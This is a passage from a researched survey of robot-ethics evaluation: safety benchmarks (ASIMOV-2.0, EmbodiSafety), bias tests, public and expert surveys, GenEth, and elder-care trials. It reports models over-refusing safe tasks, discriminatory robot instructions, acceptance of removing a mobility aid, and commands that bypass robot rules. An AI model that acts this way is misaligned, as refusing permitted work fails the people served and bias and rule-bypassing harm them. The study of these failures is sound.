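A nurse could read a constitution as easily as a set of SLEEC rules. But a language model has to interpret the constitution, so nobody can prove what the model will do with it.

*SciFi-Benchmark* took its rules from fiction. The researchers asked a language model to recall moments when a robot or AI made an important decision in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to invent alternative decisions, good and bad. This produced 9,056 questions and more than 13,000 rules. Software then built a constitution by checking one new rule at a time. It rejected any rule with ethical problems, and where two rules overlapped it kept the more important one. It accepted about 6% of the candidates for a constitution of 128 rules. Some rules still reflected their source. One, derived from the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, allows a robot to start violence against humans in immediate self-defence.

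People voted on the right answers to 51 of the questions, which covered 264 possible decisions. The model's decisions matched theirs on 79.4% without a constitution and 95.8% with one, a difference of roughly 43 decisions. The improvement seems real, but the questions were easy. In one, a defence computer must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons at major cities, and any of six more peaceful options counts as correct. The researchers also kept only the answers people agreed on, which leaves out most of what makes ethics difficult. They say the constitutions are for research only and are unsuitable where a robot needs safety guarantees.

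### ASIMOV-2.0

The second version of the benchmark, from September 2025, focuses on physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write scenarios, criticise them and turn some of them into pictures and videos. They based the injury scenarios on American emergency-room reports, to include accidents nobody would think to invent. In one, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

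| Dataset | Size | What the model must do | How people supplied the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Choose the likeliest injury and its severity, then say how a proposed action would change the risk | Five raters each; the researchers dropped scenarios with low agreement |
| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | Identify the danger, and give the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury | Five raters each; the researchers kept clips whose raters agreed closely on the moment |
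| Constraints | 164 generated pictures, each with a limit on the robot | Point to objects the robot may handle | Raters confirmed, with at least 80% agreement, that the picture contained a forbidden object |

On the written scenarios, the best general-purpose models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting the effects of an action: the top models scored 74% on whether it would remove, reduce, increase or leave the risk unchanged, and 66% on how severe the injury would be afterwards. A model that always answered "unchanged" would have scored 38% on the first question, because that was the right answer in 121 of the 319 cases.

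Performance fell again when the models had to watch the danger develop on video. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when acting would still help was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about a metre in that time.

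The models did worst on constraints involving the robot's own body. Under one constraint, each arm can lift 10 kg, anything between 10 and 20 kg needs both arms, and nothing heavier is allowed. The model has to judge weights from a picture. Before the researchers tried increasing the models' reasoning effort, between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke the constraint, and none of the major models got below 30% in any setting. The models had the most difficulty with limits on the gripper, probably because their training text and images include little about grippers. A model can therefore correctly identify heavy boxes as a danger to people and still direct a robot to lift a box that the robot will drop.

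Accuracy also depended on model size. GPT-5's two smaller versions were 20% and 5% less accurate at identifying injuries. This is a problem for robots, which need fast answers and often have to run a small model on board. More reasoning before answering helped the small models in particular, but it takes time. Targeted training may work better. Jindal and colleagues retrained one of Google's robotics models on just 200 pictures with constraints, teaching it to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden. It then broke fewer constraints than any of the major models, and its reasoning was half as long. The researchers also found no significant change in its general pointing accuracy, which matters because a model could avoid every violation by pointing at nothing.

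Raters thought no injury was likely in only 6 of the written dataset's 319 scenarios. A model that rated every scenario dangerous would therefore lose very little of its score, but a robot that treated every situation that way would be useless on a ward.

### What Google reports about its newest models

These scores are for models that their developers have since replaced. The figures for Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, come from Google itself. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model places a video frame in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It finds the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. They also claim significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. In one demonstration, the model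 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear.

In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's documentation, Google DeepMind forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, and gives healthcare and transport as examples. The company therefore does not consider one of the most capable robot models now on offer ready for jobs in elder care or driving where a malfunction could hurt someone. Elder care and driving were two of the four domains that the organisers named in 2021.

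Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed in November 2026, adds a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it moves, so that it can steer around hazards. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the company reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby, and nobody outside the company has verified the figures. They are also hard to interpret without a baseline, since a 43% rise could take safe completion from 20% to about 29% of tasks, or from 60% to about 86%. Newer models also resist malicious instructions better in the developer's own tests, though a carefully worded command can still sometimes bypass a robot's rules.

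Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the reasoning model as a supervisor that directs other programs, such as the action model, by sending them requests called tool calls. Parada says the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. These skills are closer to what a care robot needs than the ability to answer a quiz about injuries. The medicine robot's hardest decision is whether to accept a refusal or involve somebody else, and it would make that decision badly if it could not recognise its own uncertainty.

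### EmbodiSafety

The most demanding of these tests comes mainly from universities in Hong Kong and mainland China. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that earlier benchmarks were too simple, often testing only whether a robot should accept or refuse a task. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of images from a task in progress. The model must choose one of six responses. The examples are invented.

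| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Bring water to a patient who is sitting up |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | Put cleaning fluid in her glass |
| Clarify | Something essential is missing | "Give her the tablet", with two women in the room |
| Constrain | The task is acceptable with precautions | Carry hot soup past a child |
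| Recover | Something went wrong, did no lasting harm, and the robot can fix it | It has dropped a plastic cup |
| Escalate | The situation needs a person | The patient is on the floor |

The last two apply only to the sequences. To get a decision completely right, a model must choose the correct response, identify the risk behind it, and propose a workable next action. The results for six of the sixteen models tested, in percent, were as follows:

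| Model | Complete decisions, single images | Complete decisions, sequences | Went ahead when it should not have, single images | Did not simply go ahead with a safe task, single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 61.5 | 4.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 | 57.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5 | 52.8 | 5.2 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8 | 37.0 | 1.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 24.1 | 26.9 | 0.4 | 82.6 |
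| RoboBrain 2.0 7B | 19.6 | 9.6 | 51.1 | 26.1 |

The best model got only a little over half of its decisions completely right. There was also a trade-off between wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back. Qwen almost never went ahead wrongly, but it held back on more than four-fifths of the safe tasks. RoboBrain, a model designed for robots, acted much more readily and went ahead in half the cases where it should have stopped, asked or taken precautions.

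The large commercial models are cautious, and that caution would cause problems in daily use. If one request in 100 needed special care, then over 10,000 requests a robot with Claude Opus 5.5's error rates on single images would catch about 95 of the 100 risky ones and hesitate over about 4,870 safe ones. Again, under 2% of its hesitations would be justified. This probably overstates the problem, because the safe tasks in a safety benchmark are likely to look riskier than ordinary ones, and some of the hesitations would only be unnecessary precautions. Still, a care home would soon stop using a robot that asked for clarification before half its errands.

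The models also sometimes identified a risk but handled it poorly. On sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and named the right risk. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 20.2%. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the same weakness from an earlier benchmark, in which many agents perceived hazards but failed to plan safely.

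Cui and colleagues tried to improve two small models by training them on 40,000 examples. The larger model's score rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences, and it stopped attempting to fix problems that needed a person. But it also handed over 55.6% of the problems it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1%. A developer who looked only at the overall score could miss the extra work this creates for the staff who answer the calls.

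Results have improved since earlier tests. On a 2024 benchmark, according to the same survey, the most safety-conscious of eight systems rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks. On EmbodiSafety's single images, Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a harmful goal. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement is large, and it is in the ability that the 2021 organisers thought was lagging.

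### Discrimination by robots that use AI models

A model that handles hot soup safely may still treat people unequally. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated robot arm blocks with photographs of faces on them and commands such as putting the criminal in a box. A face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have done nothing. It often carried out the command anyway, and it chose Black men about 10% more often than white men. The robot used CLIP, a popular model that matches pictures with text, to interpret what it saw.

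In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on language models. They asked how a robot should treat people described by nationality, religion, disability and other characteristics, including which facial expression it should show, how far away it should stay, and whom it should rescue or trust. Some models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". Some also accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid.

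Unlike the other benchmarks, this method does not require agreement on the ideal answer. The tester changes one word about the person and keeps everything else the same, so a consistent difference in the answer is evidence of discrimination. However, a real robot rarely receives a label such as "mute". It would have to infer the label from what it sees and hears, which could introduce further errors. Both studies also tested models that are now old, so their rates should not be applied to current ones. Repeating the tests whenever a developer replaces the model in a robot would take little effort, and an operator could reasonably demand the results.

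### From a correct answer to a correct movement

Most of the scenes in ASIMOV-2.0 and EmbodiSafety are artificial, because nobody can ethically film a child being poisoned and real recordings contain few accidents. But generated scenes are probably easier than real ones. Cui and colleagues rejected frames in which blur or another object hid something important, and Jindal and colleagues discarded videos whose raters disagreed about the moment to intervene. A robot in a bedroom has to work with unclear views, such as a pill bottle in dim light behind a box of tissues.

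Some questions can also be answered without the images. When Cui and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 32.3% of the single-image decisions completely right, compared with 50.3% with them. Much of its score therefore came from the wording of the instruction. The sequences were a better test of perception. On those, the model scored higher with only the images than with only the instructions, and shuffling the earlier frames lowered its score by 13 percentage points.

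Multiple-choice questions reveal even more, because a model that has to choose between burns, poisoning and two other injuries has already been told that poisoning is possible. A robot watching the child with the pill would have to think of it unprompted, probably while doing something else. EmbodiSafety avoids this by having models explain the risk in their own words, and it used GPT-5 to mark the explanations. On a sample, GPT-5 agreed with human experts about 93% of the time, and it passed roughly one in twenty of the answers that they failed. The pass mark was also generous, because a response that covered half the necessary precautions counted as adequate. For carrying hot soup past a child, a response might pass if it said to put a lid on the soup but not to steer around her.

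Developers often write the tests used on their own models. Google DeepMind created the ASIMOV benchmarks, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's video generator to produce the second one, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least accuracy on video. The model may be better at interpreting video in general, or Google's videos may be easier for a Google model to interpret. EmbodiSafety has a milder version of this problem, because GPT-5.6 helped write the scenarios, GPT-6 Astra helped review the labels, and Cui and colleagues tested versions of both. Their ranking still looks sound, because Claude Opus 5.5 took no part in building or marking the test and also came first among the rescored models under two other AI judges.

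The largest gap in these tests is that they score answers but not the action model, which turns decisions into movement and can ruin a good one. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that action models usually get credit for completing a task, however they do it. An arm can deliver the glass while pressing too hard on something, knocking over nearby objects, or nearly dropping what it holds. Their benchmark re-examines simulated runs for such behaviour. The hardware adds other problems. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on remote servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, so its commands arrive with a delay. A smaller model on board avoids the delay, but Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that its on-board model has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those it learned from. The company does not expect its AI models to keep people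 safe by themselves. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover.

The benchmarks also cover only part of what an ethical robot would have to perceive. ASIMOV-2.0 is about injury, and EmbodiSafety is mostly about physical hazards, unclear instructions and harmful requests. Both barely cover consent, embarrassment, privacy and distress. These are harder to label, since five raters who agree that a pan is hot may not agree on whether a woman who has turned her face to the wall is refusing her pill or just tired. Until someone builds and validates a test of such things, a robot's score for noticing danger is poor evidence that it would notice a person's distress.

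## Surveys of the public, care workers and ethicists

The raters behind ASIMOV-2.0 judged physical danger. Researchers usually use surveys to find out what people think about different kinds of questions, such as whether a robot may trick a patient into taking her tablet. Some also use the answers as a standard, and judge a robot to behave well if it does what the public or a panel of experts would choose.

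### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the best-known of these surveys, used trolley-style dilemmas about driverless cars. Its website opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories.

In each dilemma, the car had to either stay on course and kill one group of up to five characters or swerve and kill another. A session had 13 dilemmas, one of which was entirely random. The other 12 contrasted the groups by sex, age, fitness, social status, number, or whether they were humans or pets. The software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

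Because all nine factors varied, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. They measured it as the probability that respondents spared characters with one attribute, minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite one. For age the difference was 0.49, so respondents spared the young about three times out of four. The other strongest preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Respondents had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

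Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries into three clusters with similar answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster (which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) than in the Western one. It was strongest in the Southern cluster (Latin America, France and some countries with French influence). People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries gave more weight to social status.

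The result for age conflicts with official advice. In 2017, a German government commission ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age, and the Munich planner leaves age out for similar reasons. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special protection will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a driverless car sacrifices a child. They do not conclude that the commission was wrong.

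### Forced choices and volunteers

The site did not let visitors answer that the car should ignore sex or age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions and gave about half of them that option. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those with the extra option wanted the car to treat men and women equally. They point out that a forced choice between black and white pedestrians might reveal racial bias but would not show that people want racist cars.

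The two percentages are compatible. Someone who wants a car to ignore sex can still choose to save the woman when the only other option is to kill her. The forced choice then records their second preference, which a carmaker could easily mistake for their first preference.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the third option, "treat equally", did not mention killing, while the first two did. When Bigman and Gray reworded it, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore people's sex.

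Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to state how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most of these visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common answer on sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although on social status the forced choices had shown a clear preference for the rich and successful. The researchers accept that the gap on social status may reflect a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

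Each slider started at the software's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, so the test was not neutral. For at least one factor, only about a third of these visitors moved the slider. The dispute therefore leaves open whether people want age to matter. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and the elderly treated equally, whereas the slider users tended to favour children.

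Paulo and Bigman argue in a later paper that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, and they propose asking about impartiality instead. If a car must hit either one person or five, one respondent may think equality requires a coin toss, while another may think it requires saving the five because every life counts the same.

The respondents were also volunteers who found the site online. With a sample of millions, the standard error for the age result is 0.0008, but this measures only random variation, not how well the volunteers represent the wider population. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not be representative and say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They are somewhat reassured that culturally similar countries gave similar answers. This makes it unlikely that the answers are noise, but people who enjoy online dilemmas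 could still differ from their neighbours in every country.

Respondents chose who should die in dilemmas where every outcome was certain. Nobody can use their answers to derive the weights that a planner such as the Munich one needs to distribute small risks.

### Lying about pills and board games

Care robots raise more ordinary questions, such as whether it is acceptable to deceive someone for her own good. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked about two situations. In one, an older adult becomes frustrated while sorting pills, and a deception might keep her engaged. In the other, a child is losing at Connect Four, and an adult or robot could let the child win by playing badly or allowing cheating.

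The researchers surveyed 100 ordinary adults online, and 22 ethics experts. The adults gave their own opinions, while the experts judged what each of five ethical theories would permit. This table shows where respondents were significantly more accepting of deception in one situation than in the other.

| Basis of the answer | One mistake each | Half the pills wrong, or five games lost in a row |
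|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults' own opinions | No significant difference | More accepting in the game |
| Ethics of care, which stresses relationships and others' needs | More accepting in the game | More accepting in the game |
| Utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics | No significant difference | More accepting in the game |
| Social justice theory | No significant difference | No significant difference |

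Both groups were warier of deception over pills than over the board game, most clearly when the person was doing badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because errors with pills can do serious harm. The explanation is plausible, but the pill situation also involved an older adult, while the board game involved a child. Some respondents may have found it more insulting to deceive an adult. A version in which the older adult plays the board game would separate the two explanations.

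The statistical test counts only respondents who answered differently for the two tasks, so it does not show that a majority accepted deception in either. Some results also depend on very few people. The researchers used the exact form of the test for small samples. In that form, the ethics-of-care result for one mistake (p = 0.03125) means that six experts answered differently for the two tasks and all six were more lenient about the game. This is weak evidence, particularly since the researchers ran a dozen such tests.

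Experts could also answer "uncertain", and did so for 22% of the pill questions and 38% of the game questions. The researchers left these answers out of the analysis. The "uncertain" answers may be among the most useful for an engineer, because they mark cases where even a specialist cannot say what the theory requires and a robot built on it would need another way to decide.

### Health workers in three countries

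Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 152 health care workers in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile, recruited through an online panel. Each participant watched short videos of four types of robot, rated each type on scales from 1 to 7, and could answer open questions about ethics. The table gives the average scores for how ethical the robot's behaviour seemed and for participants' intention to use such a robot within the next year or two.

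| Robot | Ethical rating, US | Ethical rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 6.1 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Helps patients into bed | 5.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Assists with walking | 6.2 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Participants in Mexico and Chile rated the robots as slightly more ethical but were less likely to expect to use them. Londoño and colleagues think cost may explain the lower expectation of use, since these participants often mentioned high prices and unequal access. The question was also about the near future, so a nurse who would welcome a robot but knows her hospital cannot afford one would give a low score. The type of robot made little difference, explaining less than 2% of the variation in ethical ratings.

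In their written answers, participants thought a lifting robot could protect a patient's dignity, because fewer people would see her exposed and dependent, but feared it would drop her. One pointed out that a nurse who has to watch the robot lift a patient saves no time. Many worried that robots that take vital signs would erode nurses' skills and remove a chance for human contact. In both groups, participants doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was. When they discussed fairness, the Americans tended to mention biased training data, while the Mexicans and Chileans tended to mention who could afford a robot.

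These answers would help a designer decide what to build and a hospital decide what to ask before buying. They are weaker evidence about how a robot should behave, because the respondents had not used the robots and rated short demonstrations. The survey did not include patients. Field trials are needed to find out whether residents are better off with a robot.

### A principle learned from ethicists

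The designers of the medicine robot prefer to consult specialists. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe software that turns ethicists' verdicts on particular cases into a general principle. It works as follows:

1. An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, says which is better, and scores each action on the features that matter, such as preventing harm or respecting autonomy.
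2. The software subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. It also reverses the result to make a counterexample.
3. It begins with a principle that accepts every comparison, then raises the minimum score for each feature until the principle rejects all the counterexamples. If this also excludes a genuine case, the software adds an alternative clause to cover it.
4. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the software reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a feature that was missing or score the features more finely.

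The first two cases in the Andersons' example are about whether a car should take control from its driver.

| Case | Better action | Its advantage in lane-keeping | Its advantage in autonomy | When the principle now prefers an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | +2 | It is at most 1 point worse for autonomy |
| The driver weaves between lanes with nothing ahead | Take control | +2 | −2 | It is at most 1 point worse on both features, or at least 1 point better for lane-keeping |

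After six cases, the principle had five clauses. An action is preferable under one clause if it is better at staying in lane, and under another if it is better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a child is in the road, the driver has not reacted, and the next lane is clear. Swerving is better at preventing harm and carrying on is better at staying in lane, so the principle rates each action as better than the other. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the principle. Adding this case would fix the fault, but only if somebody thinks of it.

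Five ethicists tested the software's principles by answering 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the software in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma. Chance agreement would be about 50%, since each dilemma had two possible actions.

The result is weaker than it looks, partly because one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the software every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases the software had learned from, which it fits by design. Agreement on those cases shows that other ethicists share the project's verdicts, but only the remaining 11 questions test whether the principle extends to new cases. Anderson and Anderson expected to raise the score by rewording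 the questions to bring out the relevant features, which would not change what the robot does.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change her mind. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and consider this area less suitable for autonomous systems. This is a sensible use of a survey, because designers can use the disagreement to identify where a robot should call a person. But the rule also prevents a care robot from deciding some of the cases in which it would most need ethical judgement.

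### A competition without an agreed measure

*Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (Rhim and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that turns ethical considerations into an engineering design task. The organisers assumed that there is no agreed measure of how ethical a robot is. In the first round, in 2021, competitors had to submit difficult ethical scenarios for a home robot, along with solutions, using a virtual home that contained alcohol, a mother's work materials and her handgun. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* reports that seven teams tried but only one submitted a full entry. It also says that judging was very hard because people differ about the right action, and that the organisers needed views from the wider public as well as from their eleven judges.

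The second competition received five entries, according to its organiser, Open Roboethics (2022). Entrants first wrote a policy on what the robot may fetch and for whom. Participants could then choose any of the submitted policies and program it. Separating the two steps is useful because a policy can sound wise and still be too vague to program. For example, "Use discretion with dangerous items" does not specify what a robot should do when a teenager asks for a beer.

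A competition lets judges compare designs on the same task and see the reasons behind them, which suits Moor's preference for justifications over decisions alone. But a win shows only that one panel preferred one entry to a few others. Six full entries in two years are also too few to show what good engineers could achieve.

### From agreement to right behaviour

Awad and colleagues argue that public opinion matters in practice because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose ethics they reject. They write that the public should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". But they hope that communities will decide what is right and that machines will then "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which comes close to treating a preference as a moral standard.

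Agreement is evidence that a choice is right only under certain conditions. Suppose that five judges each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. If the judges all share the same prejudice, agreement among a hundred of them is little more evidence than the opinion of one.

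The preference for high-status characters looks like a shared prejudice. It was stronger in more unequal countries, and visitors rejected it when they could state their views directly. The preference for saving more lives has better support, because equal treatment was not the most common answer to that question even when Bigman and Gray offered it as an option. A preference that persists when the question is reworded, and that people still endorse after seeing its consequences, deserves more weight than one that appears only in forced choices.

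People may also approve of a machine's explanation without knowing how the machine would act. In a survey described in PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, 286 American adults rated moral explanations from the language model GPT-4 more highly than ones written by people. EmbodiSafety showed that a model can correctly identify a risk and still propose an inadequate response to it.

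Nearly all of these surveys, like the proofs about planners, start from a complete description of the situation, so they reveal little about ethical capability and neither support nor refute the 2021 claim. They do show that engineers could already collect moral judgements by then, since GenEth and the Moral Machine both came earlier.

Majority opinion should not settle some questions, such as whether a competent patient can refuse medication. Her own decision counts for more than the opinion of 298 health workers or five ethicists. A survey can help a hospital set defaults, such as how many reminders the robot gives before it tells a nurse. The robot would still have to find out what the patient wants, since she may want fewer reminders than most people do.

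## Field trials of robots in elder care

Field trials in elder care put robots with people who cannot easily state or defend their wishes. A resident with dementia, for example, may be unable to tell a robot how many reminders she wants, or may welcome its company in the morning and be frightened of it after lunch. The trials ought to provide the best evidence of how robots treat such people, but most test whether robots make people calmer or happier.

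### The arguments over care robots

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield set out the best-known warnings in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They feared that older people would have less human contact, feel handled like objects, lose privacy and liberty, and be deceived and infantilised by robots. They asked how much control a confused person should have over a robot. They thought robots could also help people stay independent, so they did not reject care robots altogether.

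Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, collected arguments on both sides from 248 publications. Their review covers robots whose main purpose is to keep people company or help them interact with others. These are some of the arguments they found:

| Consideration | Warning | Case for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | A toy-like robot may infantilise the person who uses it | She may depend less on other people |
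| Deception | A resident with dementia may mistake the robot for an animal or a person | Some benefits, such as lower stress, may be easier to achieve if she does |
| Privacy | The robot collects health data and sends it elsewhere | A machine with no personal interest in her may intrude less than a human carer |
| Consent | She may be unable to make an informed decision about the robot | A robot that acts without her consent might protect her |
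| Human contact | The robot may replace carers and leave her lonelier | It may provide company when she has none, as in a pandemic |
| Staff | Carers may end up supervising and cleaning machines | Less tired carers may be less likely to neglect or abuse residents |

Leineweber and colleagues chose not to say which arguments are stronger, because there is no accepted method for combining ethical arguments the way statisticians combine trial results. Readers also cannot use the review to count how many publications support each argument, because after the first 100 publications the researchers mostly recorded only new points.

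Much of the disagreement about human contact depends on what the robot replaces. An hour with a robot is probably a loss if the resident would otherwise have spent it with her daughter, but not if she would have spent it alone. Both sides could therefore be right about different care homes. The warning is most serious where the robot changes how people behave, for example if the daughter visits less often because her mother now has company. Some authors in the review would object even if nobody visited less, because they think a robot cannot care about the person it looks after.

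The dispute over deception depends partly on whether residents who know that a robot is a machine benefit as much as those who think it is alive, which researchers could test. If they do, staff can tell everyone the truth without reducing the benefit. If they benefit less, a care home has to choose between honesty and comfort, and the review found no agreement on that choice.

Some authors hoped that robots would avoid the biases of human carers by treating residents alike regardless of race or gender. This argument has become weaker since Leineweber and colleagues searched the literature in early 2023, because in later tests by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, language models gave robots discriminatory instructions.

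### A robot seal in 28 nursing homes

Paro is a robot modelled on a baby harp seal. It weighs about as much as a newborn, moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes seal noises. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017), Moyle, Jones and colleagues tested it with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian nursing homes.

The trial was cluster-randomised: a computer assigned whole homes, rather than individual residents, to each group. This made residents less likely to come across another group's seal. In nine homes, 138 residents each received Paro for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents received the same seal with its robotic features disabled, which made it a plush toy. The remaining 137 residents, in nine homes, had their usual care.

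Research assistants gave the resident the seal, left, and returned to collect it. They filmed residents at several points, and trained coders measured how long each one showed various emotions or paid attention to the seal. Staff rated how often residents had been agitated over the previous two weeks. The table shows the results after ten weeks as effect sizes, which are differences between two groups as a fraction of the normal spread in scores. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

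| Outcome | Paro compared with the toy | Paro compared with usual care | Toy compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Positive verbal engagement | More (0.29) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Neutral mood | No clear difference | Less (0.18) | Less (0.20) |
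| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

An effect of 0.12 is very small. If you picked one resident from the Paro group and one from usual care at random, the one with Paro would have the better result only about 53% of the time.

When Moyle and colleagues compared Paro directly with the plush toy, they found no clear difference in agitation, although the table shows that only Paro did better than usual care. The trial therefore establishes a benefit from the robotics only for engagement. This matters ethically because a plush toy collects no data and does not behave as though it has feelings. Based on these results, a home that mainly wants calmer residents has little reason to choose the robot.

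The benefit also seems to have been brief. Going by the video scores, residents may have been slightly calmer with the seal on their laps than in the 15 minutes before each session, but the staff ratings, which covered a fortnight, showed no improvement.

The design was strong for this field, but the coders could see what the resident was holding. Each coder worked on only one group and did not know about the other groups. This limits deliberate favouritism, but differences between coders' habits could look like differences between groups. This is probably a minor problem, because the coders agreed very closely.

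On a secondary measure, residents with Paro showed more anger than those receiving usual care in weeks 1 and 5 (effect sizes of 0.20 and 0.26), and more than those with the toy in week 5 (0.22). By week 10, none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so a few would have come out this way by chance. But a resident may also have been angry because she wanted the seal taken away, and the researchers could not tell that from how long she looked angry.

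### Later trials and reviews

*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for dementia care, summarises a study in which residents with less cognitive impairment and agitation gained more from ten weeks of Paro sessions. The study recommended limiting Paro to people with low or moderate agitation, which would exclude many of the residents whom staff would most like to calm.

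*PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital trial in which 45 patients with dementia or delirium had two one-hour sessions with Paro, while another 42 spent the time with a research assistant. This is fairer to the critics than a comparison with usual care, since it tests the robot against human company. Lower pain and agitation scores in the Paro group, as reported in the title, are not enough to show that the robot was better than the research assistant.

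Reviews of care robots in general are cautiously positive. According to Market Business News, a 2025 review of 41 studies, published in the journal Geriatric Nursing, reported benefits for depression and quality of life, as well as concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered emotional support, communication, physical help and health management, so a good average result may be a poor guide to any one robot. A robot that helps people out of bed, for example, carries very different risks from one that reminds them to drink water.

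There is little evidence for particular groups. Che, Ruan and colleagues looked for studies of care robots for frail older people published from 2000 to April 2025 and included only nine, with mixed results. Bhowmick, Warren and colleagues, in *Robots for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, considered the rigour of research on people with cognitive impairment unclear enough to need a separate review.

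### Refusal, privacy and deception

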